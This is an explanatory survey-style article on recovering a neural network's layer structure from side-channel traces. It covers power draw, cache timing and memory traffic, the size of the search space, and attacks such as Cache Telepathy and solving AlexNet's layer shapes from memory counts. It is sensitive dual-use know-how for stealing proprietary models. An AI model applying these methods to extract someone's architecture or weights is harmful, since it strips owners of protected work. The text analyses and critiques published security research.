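# Recovering a neural network's layer structure from side-channel traces: the search problem and the learned methods that narrow it

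## What a side-channel trace records, and what there is to recover

Side-channel architecture extraction is the recovery of a neural network's layer structure from signals that a computer gives off while it runs the network. A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "dog", by passing blocks of numbers through a series of layers. What it computes is determined by its architecture, which is the list of layers, their order, their connections and the settings of each one, and by its weights, which are the numbers, often millions of them, that training adjusts. Companies often keep both secret, selling only the network's answers or shipping the network inside a camera or a phone. But the processor takes time, draws current and moves data to and from memory as it runs the layers, and how much of each depends on what the layers are. An unintentional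 signal of this kind is a side channel, and a recording of it over one run is a trace.

### The layers and their settings

Most of the research concerns convolutional neural networks, which engineers use mainly for images. *SoK* (Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks through physical side channels, lists only convolutional, fully connected and binarised networks as targets, and no transformers, the design behind chatbots. In a convolutional network, each layer passes the next a feature map, which is a block of numbers with a width, a height and a number of channels. A colour photograph 227 pixels square enters as a 227 × 227 × 3 block, with one channel each for red, green and blue.

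A convolutional layer holds a set of small grids of weights, known as filters or kernels. Each filter slides across the feature map in steps. At every stop the layer multiplies the filter's weights by the numbers beneath them, adds up the products and writes down a single number. One filter therefore produces one channel of output, and the number of filters equals the number of output channels. Three more settings fix the width and height of what comes out: the kernel size F (a filter of size 11 covers 11 × 11 positions), the stride S, which is the length of each step, and the padding P, which is how many rows or columns of zeros the layer adds along each edge. Settings of this sort are the layer's hyperparameters. For an input of width W,

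output width = floor((W − F + 2P) / S) + 1

where "floor" means dropping any fraction. An input 227 wide with F = 11, S = 4 and P = 1 gives 218 / 4 = 54.5, which rounds down to 54, and the output is 55 wide. Now set the padding to 0. The division gives 216 / 4 = 54 exactly, and the output is again 55 wide. So an observer who has the input width, the output width, the kernel size and the stride still cannot tell which padding the designer chose. Ambiguity of this kind runs through the whole subject; *Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators* (2023) counts among its main challenges that different layer structures can produce the same side-channel values.

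A depthwise layer is a convolution in which each filter covers one input channel instead of all of them. With 64 input channels, 64 output channels and 3 × 3 filters, an ordinary convolution needs 3 × 3 × 64 × 64 = 36,864 weights, and a depthwise one needs 3 × 3 × 64 = 576. Designers of networks for small devices use depthwise layers for this saving, and usually add a 1 × 1 convolution after each one to mix the channels. An observer who mistakes a depthwise layer in a trace for an ordinary convolution will infer too few filters from the small amount of computation.

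Pooling layers shrink a feature map by replacing each small window with its maximum or average. They have a window size, a stride and a padding, follow the same output formula, and contain no weights. In a fully connected layer, every output node takes a weighted sum of all the inputs, so the only setting that affects the layer's shape is the number of nodes. The other layers have few or no settings. An activation function applies a simple nonlinear rule to each number. The most common, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero. Batch normalisation rescales the numbers. Add and concatenation layers merge branches of the network. For instance, they can join the main path to a skip connection, a link that carries a layer's output past one or more later layers.

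Not all of these settings need separate recovery. *DeepTheft* (Gao, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), an attack that uses power readings, infers only seven: the number of filters, kernel size and stride of a convolution, the window size, stride and padding of a pooling layer, and the output size of a fully connected layer. It derives or fixes the rest. For example, the number of input channels equals the number of filters in the layer before, and a convolution's padding is derived from its kernel size. The attack also fixes "groups", the number of separate bundles into which a convolution splits its input channels, at 1. This excludes depthwise layers, which have as many groups as channels.

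### The kinds of trace

Transistors consume energy when they switch (Sanjaya, Jayasena and Mishra, 2025, *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures*), so the current a chip draws varies with the work it does. The same current creates magnetic fields that an antenna can pick up. Different layer types fetch data in different rhythms, so their sections of a power trace have different shapes.

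Memory addresses reveal layer boundaries because a layer writes its feature map to memory and the next layer reads it from the same place. A write followed by a read at the same address therefore marks a boundary, even when the data is encrypted. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) describes an attack that recovers layer structure from an accelerator, a chip built for neural networks, whose memory contents stay encrypted.

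Cache timing needs two programs on one processor that share its cache, a small, fast memory. By timing its own accesses, one program can infer what the other has just used. *Cache Telepathy* (Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas, 2018) exploits this because running a network consists largely of matrix multiplications, whose number and dimensions depend on the architecture.

| Trace | What it reveals | Access it assumes |
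|---|---|---|
| Memory addresses | Boundaries between layers, sizes of feature maps and filters, which layer feeds which | Physical access to the memory or its connections |
| Cache timing | Number of matrix multiplications and the dimensions of the matrices | A program on the same processor as the network; no physical contact |
| Latency (running time) | Amount of computation, and so the number of nodes in a fully connected layer; some activation functions | For the whole network, the ability to send inputs and time the answers; for single layers, a finer trace that shows where each one starts |
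| Power draw | Layer types and boundaries; roughly how much computation each layer does | A probe on the device, a software energy meter, or a remote measurement that stands in for power |
| Electromagnetic emission | Much the same as power | A probe close to the chip or, with special equipment, an antenna a few metres away |

The right-hand column determines who is at risk. A probe suits an attacker who owns the camera that runs the network, while a shared cache is a problem for cloud customers who rent part of a machine. Power can be measured in both settings. Intel processors contain an energy meter that software can read, and after researchers showed that it leaks secrets, operating systems restricted it to administrators. Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that they could still read it from inside a Docker container, the isolated environment in which many cloud services run a customer's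 program. Docker's security team acknowledged the problem and prepared a fix. The meter gave one reading per millisecond, while the magnetic probe in the attack they compare with theirs gave at least 47.

Horváth and colleagues note that the physical attacks in their survey assume a device without countermeasures and an attacker who has a second, identical device to practise on. Studies of what a signal reveals do not always capture it as an attacker would. In *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2019) worked out what a graphics processor's memory traffic reveals about a network, but they took the readings from the manufacturer's profiling tool instead of a tap on the wires.

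### Why the architecture is worth protecting

A network's architecture largely determines how accurate and how fast it is, and finding a good one takes expertise and a great deal of computing, so the architecture is commercially valuable in itself. Recovering it is also a step towards extracting the weights. Horváth and colleagues found that every weight-extraction method in their survey either recovers the architecture first or assumes that the attacker already has it. In these methods, the attacker guesses a weight, computes the intermediate result it would produce, and checks that result against the trace. The attacker can't compute the intermediate result without knowing the shape of the layer. If the owner has deployed a standard design with publicly available weights, the attacker only needs to identify the design to download a working substitute.

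Extracting weights from a network's inputs and outputs alone, without any side channel, also long required knowing the architecture. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, remove this requirement for fully connected ReLU networks, whose architecture is just the number of layers and the width of each. They start by guessing that a layer has a single node, run part of the weight recovery, and raise the guess by one until the results fit. One of the signals they use is that if the guess is too large by three, the recovered weight vectors of the next layer end in exactly three zeros. The method needs the network's raw numerical output, and it works on deep networks in practice, which they believe is a first. Keeping the architecture secret now gives these networks little protection. A convolutional network has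 many more settings to guess, and extracting its weights this way still appears to require knowing the architecture.

Membership inference is the attempt to determine whether a particular record, such as one patient's scan, was in the training data. Gao and colleagues list it and training-data reconstruction among the attacks that can rely on knowing the architecture, but they test neither.

Hu and colleagues measured how much an extracted architecture helps an attacker make adversarial examples, which are inputs changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a network give a wrong answer. An attacker who cannot look inside the target trains a substitute network on the target's answers, builds adversarial images against the substitute, then tries them on the target. When the substitutes used common architectures, 14.6% to 25.5% of attempts to force a chosen wrong answer succeeded,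 compared with 75.9% when the substitute used the extracted architecture.

### Scoring a recovered architecture

Four scores recur in this literature, and they measure different things.

Edit-distance error is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the predicted sequence of layer types into the true one, divided by the length of the true sequence and averaged over the test networks. A perfect prediction scores 0. Hu and colleagues report 0.040 for ResNet34, an image network, or about four edits per hundred layers. Gao and colleagues report one minus the length-normalised distance as "Levenshtein distance accuracy", where 100% is perfect.

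Segmentation accuracy is the share of points in the trace to which a method gives the right layer type. F1 applies to one hyperparameter at a time. For kernel size 3, for example, precision is the share of layers labelled "3" that really have that size, recall is the share of layers with that size that the method found, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Exact match, the strictest measure, is the share of networks in which every layer is right or, in a stricter version, every layer and every hyperparameter.

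Exact match is also the most relevant score for weight extraction, where one wrong layer can spoil the extraction of every layer after it. Exact-match rates fall quickly with depth. If a method gets each layer right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it recovers all of a 100-layer network only about 37% of the time.

A toy example shows how much the scores can differ. Suppose a network's layers are convolution, ReLU, convolution, ReLU, pooling and fully connected, and its 100-point trace has 40, 2, 40, 2, 6 and 10 points from them, in that order. Both convolutions have kernel size 3. Reading A labels the four ReLU points as convolution, which merges the two convolutions and reduces the sequence to convolution, pooling, fully connected, three edits from the true one. A classifier then correctly predicts a kernel size of 3 for the merged segment. Reading B gets the sequence right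 but starts each ReLU eight points early and gives the second convolution's kernel size as 5.

| Score | Reading A | Reading B |
|---|---|---|
| Edit-distance error (0 is best) | 0.50 | 0 |
| Segmentation accuracy | 96% | 84% |
| F1 for kernel size 3, over the stretches that reach the classifier | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Exact match, layer types only | no | yes |
| Exact match, types and settings | no | no |

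Reading A scores higher on two measures but misses half the network. Something similar happened when Gao and colleagues retrained the method behind the magnetic-probe attack on their own power traces. It labelled 89.88% of the points correctly, but its sequence accuracy was 54.45%. In their traces a single convolution can fill more than half the points while a fully connected layer may get one or two, so a method can miss many small layers with almost no drop in segmentation accuracy. The comparison puts the older method at a disadvantage, because it was designed for a much faster signal, on which it had a sequence accuracy of 88.2%. Its F1 scores in the second step were still close to those of *DeepTheft*, because only points with the right layer type went on to that step.

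### Four views on narrowing the search

A trace seldom determines every setting, so researchers have developed different ways to narrow down the architectures that remain possible. Some solve equations, as in the attack on encrypted memory that Mohammadi and colleagues describe. They take the sizes that can be read from the trace and keep only the layer settings that satisfy the arithmetic. Others, including Hu and Gao and their colleagues, train recognisers on traces of networks whose architecture they know, then apply them to the trace of an unknown network. Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *TPUXtract*, work layer by layer, running candidate layers on an identical device and keeping the one whose trace matches before moving to the next. The last approach matches the trace against known networks. In *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024), for example, a classifier picks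 one of 15 standard designs. This approach relies on the fact that most deployed networks follow a common design, which Horváth and colleagues also observe.

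## How many architectures are possible

Each setting a designer can choose multiplies the number of possible networks. If each layer can be configured in 100 ways, there are 10,000 possible two-layer networks and a million three-layer ones. Real networks have dozens of layers. Published totals for well-known designs range from trillions to 47-digit numbers, and much of the difference comes from what the researchers chose to count.

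### Multiplying the settings

In the 2020 version of their cache attack, Yan and colleagues counted the possible architectures for two standard image networks, using only settings they considered reasonable. The number of filters in a convolutional layer could be any multiple of 64 from 64 to 2,048 (32 choices), and each filter could be 1 to 11 positions wide (11 choices), which gives 32 × 11 = 352 settings per layer. A fully connected layer could have 256, 512, 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 or 8,192 nodes, which gives 6 settings.

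The simpler of the two networks is VGG-16, a plain chain of 13 convolutional layers and 3 fully connected ones. The convolutional layers come in five blocks, and the layers within a block share the same number and size of filters. Yan and colleagues counted one layer from each block:

352^5 ≈ 5.4 × 10^12

or 5.4 trillion architectures.

ResNet-50 has skip connections, so they also had to count the ways of wiring the layers together. For L layers they allow L × 2^(L−1) ways. They treat the network as four different modules of four convolutional layers each. Four layers can be wired in 4 × 2^3 = 32 ways, so one module has

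32 × 352^4 ≈ 4.9 × 10^11

possible forms. Raising this to the fourth power, for the four modules, gives about 6 × 10^46.

The wiring formula is given without a derivation, and a different rule would give a different count. If any layer may pass its output to any later one, four layers have six possible links, each present or absent. That makes 2^6 = 64 wirings, though some leave a layer with no input. The choice of rule hardly matters at this size, but for 16 layers wired as one piece, the formula gives about 524,000 wirings and the looser rule gives 2^120. The total for ResNet-50 therefore assumes that skip connections stay inside a module. They do in ResNet-50, but an attacker facing an unknown network would not know that.

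### The same network, different totals

In the 2018 preprint of the same paper, Yan and colleagues put the search space for VGG-16 at about 4 × 10^35, more than 10^22 times the later figure. Neither the network nor the list of settings had changed. The preprint's total covers all 13 convolutional layers and all 3 fully connected ones, instead of one layer per block. (Multiplying out 352^13 × 6^3 gives 2.8 × 10^35, a little less than they report, but the gap is trivial at this scale.)

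The smaller count assumes that the attacker knows which layers are copies of each other. An attacker may well guess this from a pattern that repeats in the trace, but a count of the possibilities before the attack shouldn't use information from the trace. The figure for ResNet-50 hardly changed between the versions because the preprint already counted only the four modules. Counting each of the 49 convolutional layers on ResNet-50's main path separately would give more than 10^124 architectures, even before counting the ways to connect the layers.

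Both versions also make the substantial assumption that the attacker knows how many layers there are and what type each one is. Yan and colleagues call this conservative, and say in the preprint that a real attacker would face a larger space. Mohammadi and colleagues note that an observer can count the layers of a simple model from repetitions in its trace, but that this gets harder on parallel hardware such as FPGAs, chips whose circuits the user can reconfigure. In *DeepSniffer* (2020), Hu, Liang and colleagues pointed out that the software on graphics processors may run one layer as several operations and choose them as it runs, which makes even the number of layers hard to read.

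Kurian and colleagues do not assume that the attacker knows a layer's type. For each layer, their attack on Google's Edge TPU, a small accelerator chip, considers every option in this grid:

| Layer type | Options multiplied | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 9 filter counts × 6 kernel sizes × 2 strides × 2 paddings × 2 activation functions | 432 |
| Depthwise convolution | 6 kernel sizes × 2 strides × 2 paddings × 2 activation functions | 48 |
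| Pooling | 6 window sizes × 2 strides × 2 paddings × maximum or average | 48 |
| Fully connected | 1,000 node counts × 5 activation functions | 5,000 |
| Any of the four | | 5,528 |

They describe this space as ten times larger than that of the most comprehensive earlier side-channel attacks, which considered a few hundred settings per layer. Over nine tenths of the settings are widths for fully connected layers. Without those, 528 settings remain, close to the number they say earlier attacks covered. Convolutional networks usually have their fully connected layers at the end, so for most layers of such a network the other 5,000 settings are for the wrong type of layer.

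A grid can also be too small, and an attacker can't find an architecture that the grid leaves out. Yan and colleagues allow no fewer than 64 filters, but the first layer of the MobileNet version that Kurian and colleagues attacked, a network for phones, has 8. Kurian and colleagues allow only powers of two, which rules out 192 filters, and no more than 1,000 nodes in a fully connected layer, which rules out two of VGG-16's three fully connected layers. One of their illustrations has a pooling window 10 wide, although their grid stops at 7. As they say, the grid can be extended to any configuration, but every option added to a layer's list multiplies the number of possible architectures.

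People who design networks by automated search also face too many candidates. *Spiking Neural Network Architecture Search* (2025), a survey about networks whose units communicate in pulses, describes spaces of billions of candidates. Designers shrink these spaces by keeping to patterns that have worked before, which risks excluding the best design. An attacker who does the same risks excluding the architecture the target network actually uses.

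Kurian and colleagues show that a recogniser trained in advance cannot identify each layer separately, so the options for each layer multiply instead of adding up. They recorded two small networks with identical pooling layers, one after a convolution with 8 filters and the other after a convolution with 32. The pooling layers produced very different traces because the second had four times as many channels to process. A recogniser for the second layer therefore has to cover every combination of first and second layer, about 25 million by their rounded figures, and a recogniser for the third layer has to cover every combination of three.

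The paper's formula for a whole network multiplies the sizes of all these recognisers together. Adding them would make more sense, since the attacker trains one for each layer. The sum is still too large to be feasible, at roughly 5,528 raised to the number of layers. The paper's method avoids multiplying the possibilities across layers by identifying each layer before moving to the next.

### Counting in bits

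Numbers like 10^46 are hard to compare, so this section counts the bits of information an attacker needs to narrow the candidates to one. Each bit halves the list, so the number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of candidates. For example, 8 candidates take 3 bits and 1,024 take 10. The bits for separate layers add together, so a convolutional layer with 352 possible settings takes about 8.5 bits and five such layers take about 42.

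| What is counted | Architectures | Bits | Bits per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, one convolutional layer per block | 5.4 × 10^12 | 42 | 8.5 |
| VGG-16, all 16 layers | 4 × 10^35 | 118 | 7.4 |
| ResNet-50, four modules of four layers, with wiring | 6 × 10^46 | 155 | 9.7 |
| VGG-16's 16 layers on the Edge TPU grid, types known | 2 × 10^45 | 151 | 9.4 |
| 16 layers on the Edge TPU grid, types unknown | 8 × 10^59 | 199 | 12.4 |

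The first three rows convert the totals from Yan and colleagues. The last two apply the grid from Kurian and colleagues to a network of the same size, a calculation that isn't in their paper.

The two networks in the 2020 paper need similar numbers of bits per layer, 8.5 for VGG-16 and 9.7 for ResNet-50. Their counts of possible architectures differ by 34 orders of magnitude, mostly because the calculation covers 16 layers for ResNet-50 and 5 for VGG-16. Wiring accounts for only 20 of ResNet-50's 155 bits. On the Edge TPU grid, knowing the layer types in advance saves about 48 bits, more than VGG-16's 42-bit total.

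Measuring the search space in bits also shows how much information a trace has to supply. In their best case, Yan and colleagues narrowed VGG-16 from about 42 bits to 4, or 16 candidates, so the trace and the arithmetic that links the layers supplied the other 38 bits.

These figures are upper limits for the grids in question, because they treat every setting as equally likely, while designers tend to favor some settings over others. If nine layers in ten have filters 3 positions wide and the rest are spread evenly over the other ten widths, finding a layer's filter width takes 0.8 bits of information on average, compared with 3.5 if all 11 widths were equally common. An attacker who knows designers' habits starts with a much smaller search problem, as long as the target's designer shared them.

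*AIRAVATA* (Duddu and Rao, 2019) measures an attack by how much it reduces uncertainty about the target network. It uses a probabilistic graph to link each type of attack to the attributes it can reveal, such as the number of layers or their types, and then computes how much an attacker learns from a combination of attacks. This is better than counting possible architectures because it allows for measurement errors. But the probabilities are subjective, and Duddu and Rao chose the links from their knowledge of published attacks, so the results depend on their judgement.

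### Testing candidates by training them

An attacker without any trace could still guess the architecture. In the procedure Yan and colleagues describe, the attacker makes up a set of inputs and collects the target's answers, then trains one candidate architecture after another on those answers until one predicts well enough.

For illustration, they assume that training one candidate takes two days on one graphics processor at about $3 an hour, or $144 per candidate. Trying all 5.4 trillion candidates for VGG-16 would cost nearly $800 trillion, several times the world's yearly economic output, and would take a million processors about 30,000 years. Even if training became a thousand times cheaper, which would offset 10 of the 42 bits, the search would still cost almost $800 billion.

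Training the candidates becomes affordable only once a trace has ruled out nearly all of them. The 16 that remained for VGG-16 would cost about $2,000 to train, and the 512 that remained for ResNet-50 about $74,000. When the target ran on a different mathematics library, 6,144 candidates remained for ResNet-50 and the cost rose above $884,000.

Accuracy is a poor way to choose among the candidate architectures that remain after an attack. Yan and colleagues say that the candidates left after their attack have the same or very similar settings to the target and so perform very similarly. That is fine for an attacker who only wants a working substitute, but one who wants to extract the weights needs every layer to be exactly right, and training can't distinguish candidates that perform alike.

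Hu and colleagues also write that an attacker who knows the number and types of the layers still needs 40 GPU-days to search for a seven-layer network with a simple chain structure. This misreports the paper they cite, *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* by Oh, Augustin and colleagues (2017). Oh and colleagues spent the 40 GPU-days training 10,000 small networks to read handwritten digits, at about five minutes each. They then used these networks to train another network that predicts a hidden network's attributes from its answers to 100 queries. The number of layers was one of the predicted attributes, so they did not assume it was known.

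Their results are more encouraging for an attacker than you might expect from the 40 GPU-days. Their best method identified the kernel size 97.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and the number of convolutional layers 80.3% of the time, compared with 33.3%. But the search space was very small. They drew their networks from 18,144 combinations of options, which include only 288 different architectures, fewer than Yan and colleagues allow for a single convolutional layer. The other options set how the network was trained and on which data. The same collection would have taken 20,000 GPU-days if each network had taken two GPU-days instead of five minutes.

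The work a search takes depends on how the attacker checks each guess. Shen and colleagues use algebra to check the width of one layer at a time, without any training. For three hidden layers of 64 nodes each, counting up from 1 takes 192 guesses. An attacker who could only test complete architectures would have 64^3 = 262,144 combinations of widths up to 64 to consider.

That method covers only fully connected networks. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) claims a similar result for convolutional networks, which have many more settings. It reads the convolution and pooling settings directly from the positions of the recovered weights. If the result holds up, an attacker can extract a convolutional network from its outputs without knowing its architecture in advance.

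### What the total running time adds

Most attackers can't measure a chip's activity layer by layer, but anyone who can send a network an input can time its response. Layers run one after another, so a deeper network usually takes longer. Duddu, Samanta and colleagues (2018), in *Stealing Neural Networks via Timing Side Channels*, tested how well this time predicts depth. They timed 100 networks of known depth on a server processor and fitted several statistical models to the results. The best model, a random forest (which averages the predictions of many decision trees), explained 86% of the variation in depth, with a typical error of about two layers.

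Running time is an ambiguous guide to depth because wider layers also take longer. Duddu and colleagues measured 0.86 seconds for one variant of VGG-16 but 0.76 for the standard VGG-19, which has three more layers. Time also depends on image size. The same VGG design took 0.44 seconds on small greyscale digits and 0.64 on slightly larger colour photographs, so an attacker has to repeat the timing for each kind of input, on the same type of processor as the target. Duddu and colleagues made all their measurements locally. Network delays would add noise, and they describe how to allow for it but do not test this.

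After estimating the depth, they searched for the rest of the architecture by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices according to a reward. A small controller network proposes an architecture of that depth. The attacker trains a network with that architecture to imitate the target's outputs, and the controller uses the trained network's accuracy as the reward that guides its next proposal. They tried 50 architectures for each target, choosing from two kernel sizes (3 and 5) and three filter counts (32, 64 and 128).

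| True depth | Estimated depth, before rounding up | Target's accuracy | Substitute's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8.8 | 88.03% | 86.06% |
| 11 | 10.15 | 89.26% | 85.65% |
| 13 | 12.8 | 90.19% | 85.3% |

All three depth estimates were right, but the middle one was right only because Duddu and colleagues rounded up instead of to the nearest whole number. The substitute models came within five percentage points of their targets, and the gap grew with depth.

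The substitutes did not have the same architectures as their targets, however. The 9-layer target consisted of pairs of convolutions with 32, 64 and then 128 filters, all with kernel size 3, and a pooling layer after each pair. Its substitute had eight convolutions in a row, with filter counts that jumped between 32 and 128 and a mixture of kernel sizes, followed by a single pooling layer. The search could not have found any of the three targets, because Duddu and colleagues had left out the type of pooling that all of them used. The two deeper targets also had layers of 256 filters, twice the maximum that the search allowed.

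The results therefore show that a network of roughly the right depth can learn to give similar answers, which is a much weaker achievement than recovering the architecture. It isn't clear how much even the depth contributed, because the paper reports no search with the wrong depth for comparison. By bit count, it can't have been much, since picking the right depth out of twelve equally likely ones provides 3.6 bits, while specifying the kernel sizes and filter counts of the deepest substitute takes 31, even on this very small grid.

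## Solving for each layer's shape from counted operations

A great many architectures can have the same total running time. Counts of each layer's reads and writes narrow the search much faster. A convolution of a given shape always reads the same number of inputs and weights and writes the same number of outputs, whatever the input image. An attacker can therefore treat the counts as equations and solve for the layer's settings.

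Solving for layer shapes from operation counts requires neither a collection of training traces nor an identical device to practise on. Unusual networks are no harder than familiar ones because the arithmetic is the same, whereas a trained recogniser may fail on designs unlike those in its training data. The true counts also stay the same from run to run, so an attacker can repeat the measurement and average away much of the noise. In *NeuroPlug*, Shrivastava and Sarangi (2024) use this kind of averaging as one step in breaking several published defences.

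### From memory traffic to equations

An accelerator's own memory is usually too small for a whole layer's data, so the chip fetches feature maps and filters from main memory piece by piece and writes the results back. Encryption hides the values but not the addresses, so an observer can still count memory accesses. Shrivastava and Sarangi list four quantities: how many bytes a layer moves, how often it reads the same byte again, how much traffic passes between writing a byte and reading it back, and how long the layer takes. Filters are easy to tell from feature maps because the chip reads filters but never writes them.

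Yan and colleagues credit Hua and colleagues with the first attack of this kind on an accelerator, in 2018. To see how the equations work, take a layer whose input is W wide with D channels. It has K filters of width F, and the output it stores is V wide. Then

weights = F × F × D × K

stored outputs = V × V × K

The attacker already knows W and D, either from the input image or from solving the previous layer. Two equations remain for K, F and V, and the output formula adds the stride, the padding and any pooling as further unknowns. The unknowns outnumber the equations, but they must be whole numbers, so usually only a few combinations work. The layer's running time provides a rough check because it grows with the number of multiplications. Each weight is multiplied once at each filter position, so this number is the number of weights times the number of positions.

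### Two answers for one layer

AlexNet is a 2012 image network with five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. Its second convolutional layer receives a 27 × 27 × 96 feature map, and the trace shows 614,400 weights and 43,264 stored outputs. Dividing the weights by the 96 input channels leaves F × F × K = 6,400, where F is the filter width and K is the number of filters. Ten filter widths satisfy this equation, from width 1 with 6,400 filters to width 80 with a single filter.

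The stored outputs remove half of them. Dividing 43,264 by the number of filters has to give a square number, and only widths 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 pass. The last three would need outputs 52, 104 and 208 wide. If the padding is narrower than the filter, a convolution can't widen its input by more than F − 1, which limits those outputs to 46, 66 and 106. Two solutions remain:

| | 256 filters of width 5 | 64 filters of width 10 |
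|---|---|---|
| Weights | 5 × 5 × 96 × 256 = 614,400 | 10 × 10 × 96 × 64 = 614,400 |
| Stride and padding | 1 and 2 | 1 and 4 |
| Output width before pooling | 27 | 26 |
| Pooling | window 3, stride 2 | none |
| Stored outputs | 13 × 13 × 256 = 43,264 | 26 × 26 × 64 = 43,264 |
| Multiplications | 27 × 27 × 614,400 ≈ 448 million | 26 × 26 × 614,400 ≈ 415 million |

AlexNet uses the solution with 256 filters. Memory footprints can't distinguish the two solutions, however precisely the attacker measures them. Doubling the filter width multiplies the weights per filter by four, and having a quarter as many filters cancels this exactly. The total size of the stored outputs also stays the same, because each filter's output is four times as large.

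The two solutions differ by about 7% in their number of multiplications, so a precise enough timing would distinguish them. The 2018 attack kept both. Its timing check must have been fairly loose, because the options it kept for AlexNet's fifth layer range from 15% fewer multiplications than the true layer to 16% more.

The mistake in the second layer's output shape doesn't show up in the third layer. AlexNet's third convolutional layer has 884,736 weights and stores 13 × 13 × 384 outputs. If the second layer's output was 13 × 13 × 256, filters of width 3 fit these counts. If it was 26 × 26 × 64, filters of width 6 with a stride of 2 fit them equally well and require exactly the same number of multiplications. Both possibilities give the third layer the same output shape, so nothing later in the network can distinguish them.

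The attack left 24 possible structures for AlexNet, with two options for the first layer, two for the second and third layers together, one for the fourth and six for the fifth (2 × 2 × 1 × 6). The list looks longer than necessary, because three of the six options for the fifth layer have 1,024 filters of width 3. These would need 3.5 million weights, four times as many as the layer has, so an exact weight count would have ruled them out and halved the total to 12.

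The 24 candidate networks were few enough that the researchers trained them all. The networks' accuracy on test images ranged from 46.5% to 58.8%. AlexNet, the target, reached 57.3%, and three of the wrong candidates did better. An attacker who chose the most accurate candidate would therefore have had a slightly better classifier than the target but the wrong architecture.

Repeated structure can narrow the search. SqueezeNet, a compact image network, has eight blocks of the same kind between an opening and a closing convolution. The equations allowed 329 versions of the whole network, but only nine remained when the researchers assumed that all eight blocks had identical settings. Each of the nine had a different opening layer. The researchers trained each one for three passes through the training images, about 4% of the roughly 70 passes used for the original network, and the accuracies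 already differed clearly.

### Counting blocks in a shared cache

A cloud customer who shares a processor with the target can't see the target's memory addresses. In the attack by Yan and colleagues, the attacker times the shared cache, which reveals only when the target's program enters certain routines of its mathematics library. That is enough to recover the dimensions of the matrices the library multiplies.

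Software commonly computes a convolution as one large matrix multiplication. The first matrix has K rows, each holding one filter's F × F × D weights. The second has one column per filter position, holding the patch of input beneath the filter there. The three dimensions are therefore K, F × F × D and the number of positions. For AlexNet's second layer they would be 256, 2,400 and 729. If the layer instead had 64 filters of width 10, they would be 64, 9,600 and 676. The matrix multiplication gives each dimension separately, whereas the memory footprint gives only the product of the first two, which is 614,400 in both cases.

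The filter width follows from the number of channels in the layer before: √(2,400 / 96) = 5. Comparing the number of stops in one layer with the number in the next gives the padding and the reduction in size between them. The attack can't distinguish a convolution with a stride of 2 from a pooling layer, since both shrink the feature map. It also assumes square filters, because a 2 × 4 filter has the same number of weights as a 1 × 8 one. It can distinguish ReLU from sigmoid and tanh, which usually call a standard mathematical library while ReLU doesn't. If the matrices are large, long pauses between multiplications are a sign of skip connections.

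To get the dimensions, the attacker counts blocks. Fast libraries cut a large matrix into blocks that fit in the cache, and the block size is either public or easy to work out. In OpenBLAS, an open-source library, the blocks on the test machine were 512 long in one dimension and 256 in another. When a matrix doesn't divide evenly, OpenBLAS splits the end of it into two smaller blocks of equal size, and the time these take shows how large they are:

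size = (number of blocks − 2) × B + 2 × (time for a small block / time for a full block) × B

where B is the full block size. Suppose B is 512 and the attacker counts five blocks, the last two of which take three quarters of the usual time. The dimension is 3 × 512 + 2 × 0.75 × 512 = 2,304.

The formula needs at least one full block to compare against, so it fails for any dimension no larger than twice the block size, and the attacker learns only a range of possible values. This happened in most layers of ResNet-50's second and third modules. The attack almost always recovered the number of filters accurately, because the library handles that dimension in strips only 24 wide.

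Requiring whole numbers then rules out many of the remaining candidates. For the third layer of ResNet-50's second module, Yan and colleagues could only narrow F × F × D to between 68 and 384. They estimated D, the number of input channels, at 118. A filter width of 1 gives 118, which is in the range, and a width of 2 gives 472, which is too large, so the width must be 1. The true number of channels is 128, but that leads to the same width. They rounded their estimate of the number of filters to the nearest multiple of 64 and got 512, which is correct.

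They found the stride between the first and second modules in the same way. The last layer of the first module had about 3,072 stops, and the first layer of the second had between 524 and 1,536. A stride or pooling window of 2 divides the number of stops by four, to 768, and no other whole number gives a count in that range. The true count is 784, from a 28 × 28 feature map, but the 2% error didn't matter because the stride had to be a whole number.

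Rounding to a multiple of 64 can rule out the correct filter count, though. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters, halfway between 64 and 128, so this procedure would assign it one of those values instead.

Yan and colleagues measured the cache in two ways. Flush+Reload gives a clean signal, but the attacker and the target must share one copy of the library in memory. Prime+Probe needs only a shared cache and is noisier. They tested both methods with OpenBLAS and with MKL, a widely used library from Intel whose source code is secret. They worked out MKL's block sizes by making matrices gradually larger and watching for extra blocks. The table gives the number of architectures left:

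| Library | Measurement | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before the attack) | | 5.4 × 10^12 | 6 × 10^46 |
| OpenBLAS | Flush+Reload | 16 | 512 |
| OpenBLAS | Prime+Probe | 16 | 512 |
| Intel MKL | Flush+Reload | 64 | 6,144 |
| Intel MKL | Prime+Probe | 1,936 | 5.7 × 10^15 |

The bottom row is the worst case and a realistic one. Yan and colleagues point out that most cloud providers have turned off the memory sharing that Flush+Reload depends on, so a cloud attacker would probably have to use Prime+Probe. That makes no difference if the target runs OpenBLAS, but if it runs MKL, training the 1,936 candidates for VGG-16 would cost about $279,000 at the price Yan and colleagues assume, and there would be too many candidates for ResNet-50 to train.

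The trouble with MKL is that it multiplies small matrices with a simpler routine that doesn't copy blocks into a buffer first, and Prime+Probe could extract nothing useful from that routine. ResNet-50's first three modules have 41,472 candidates, and the fourth multiplies that total by about 140 billion. Even without MKL, the figures for successful searches count repeated layers only once, as the figure of nine SqueezeNets did.

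The experiments all ran on one four-core workstation, with the network in a single thread and the attacker's program on a separate core. The table therefore doesn't show how well the attack would work on a busy cloud server, where other programs use the cache and the library may split each multiplication among several threads.

### Watching data move inside the chip

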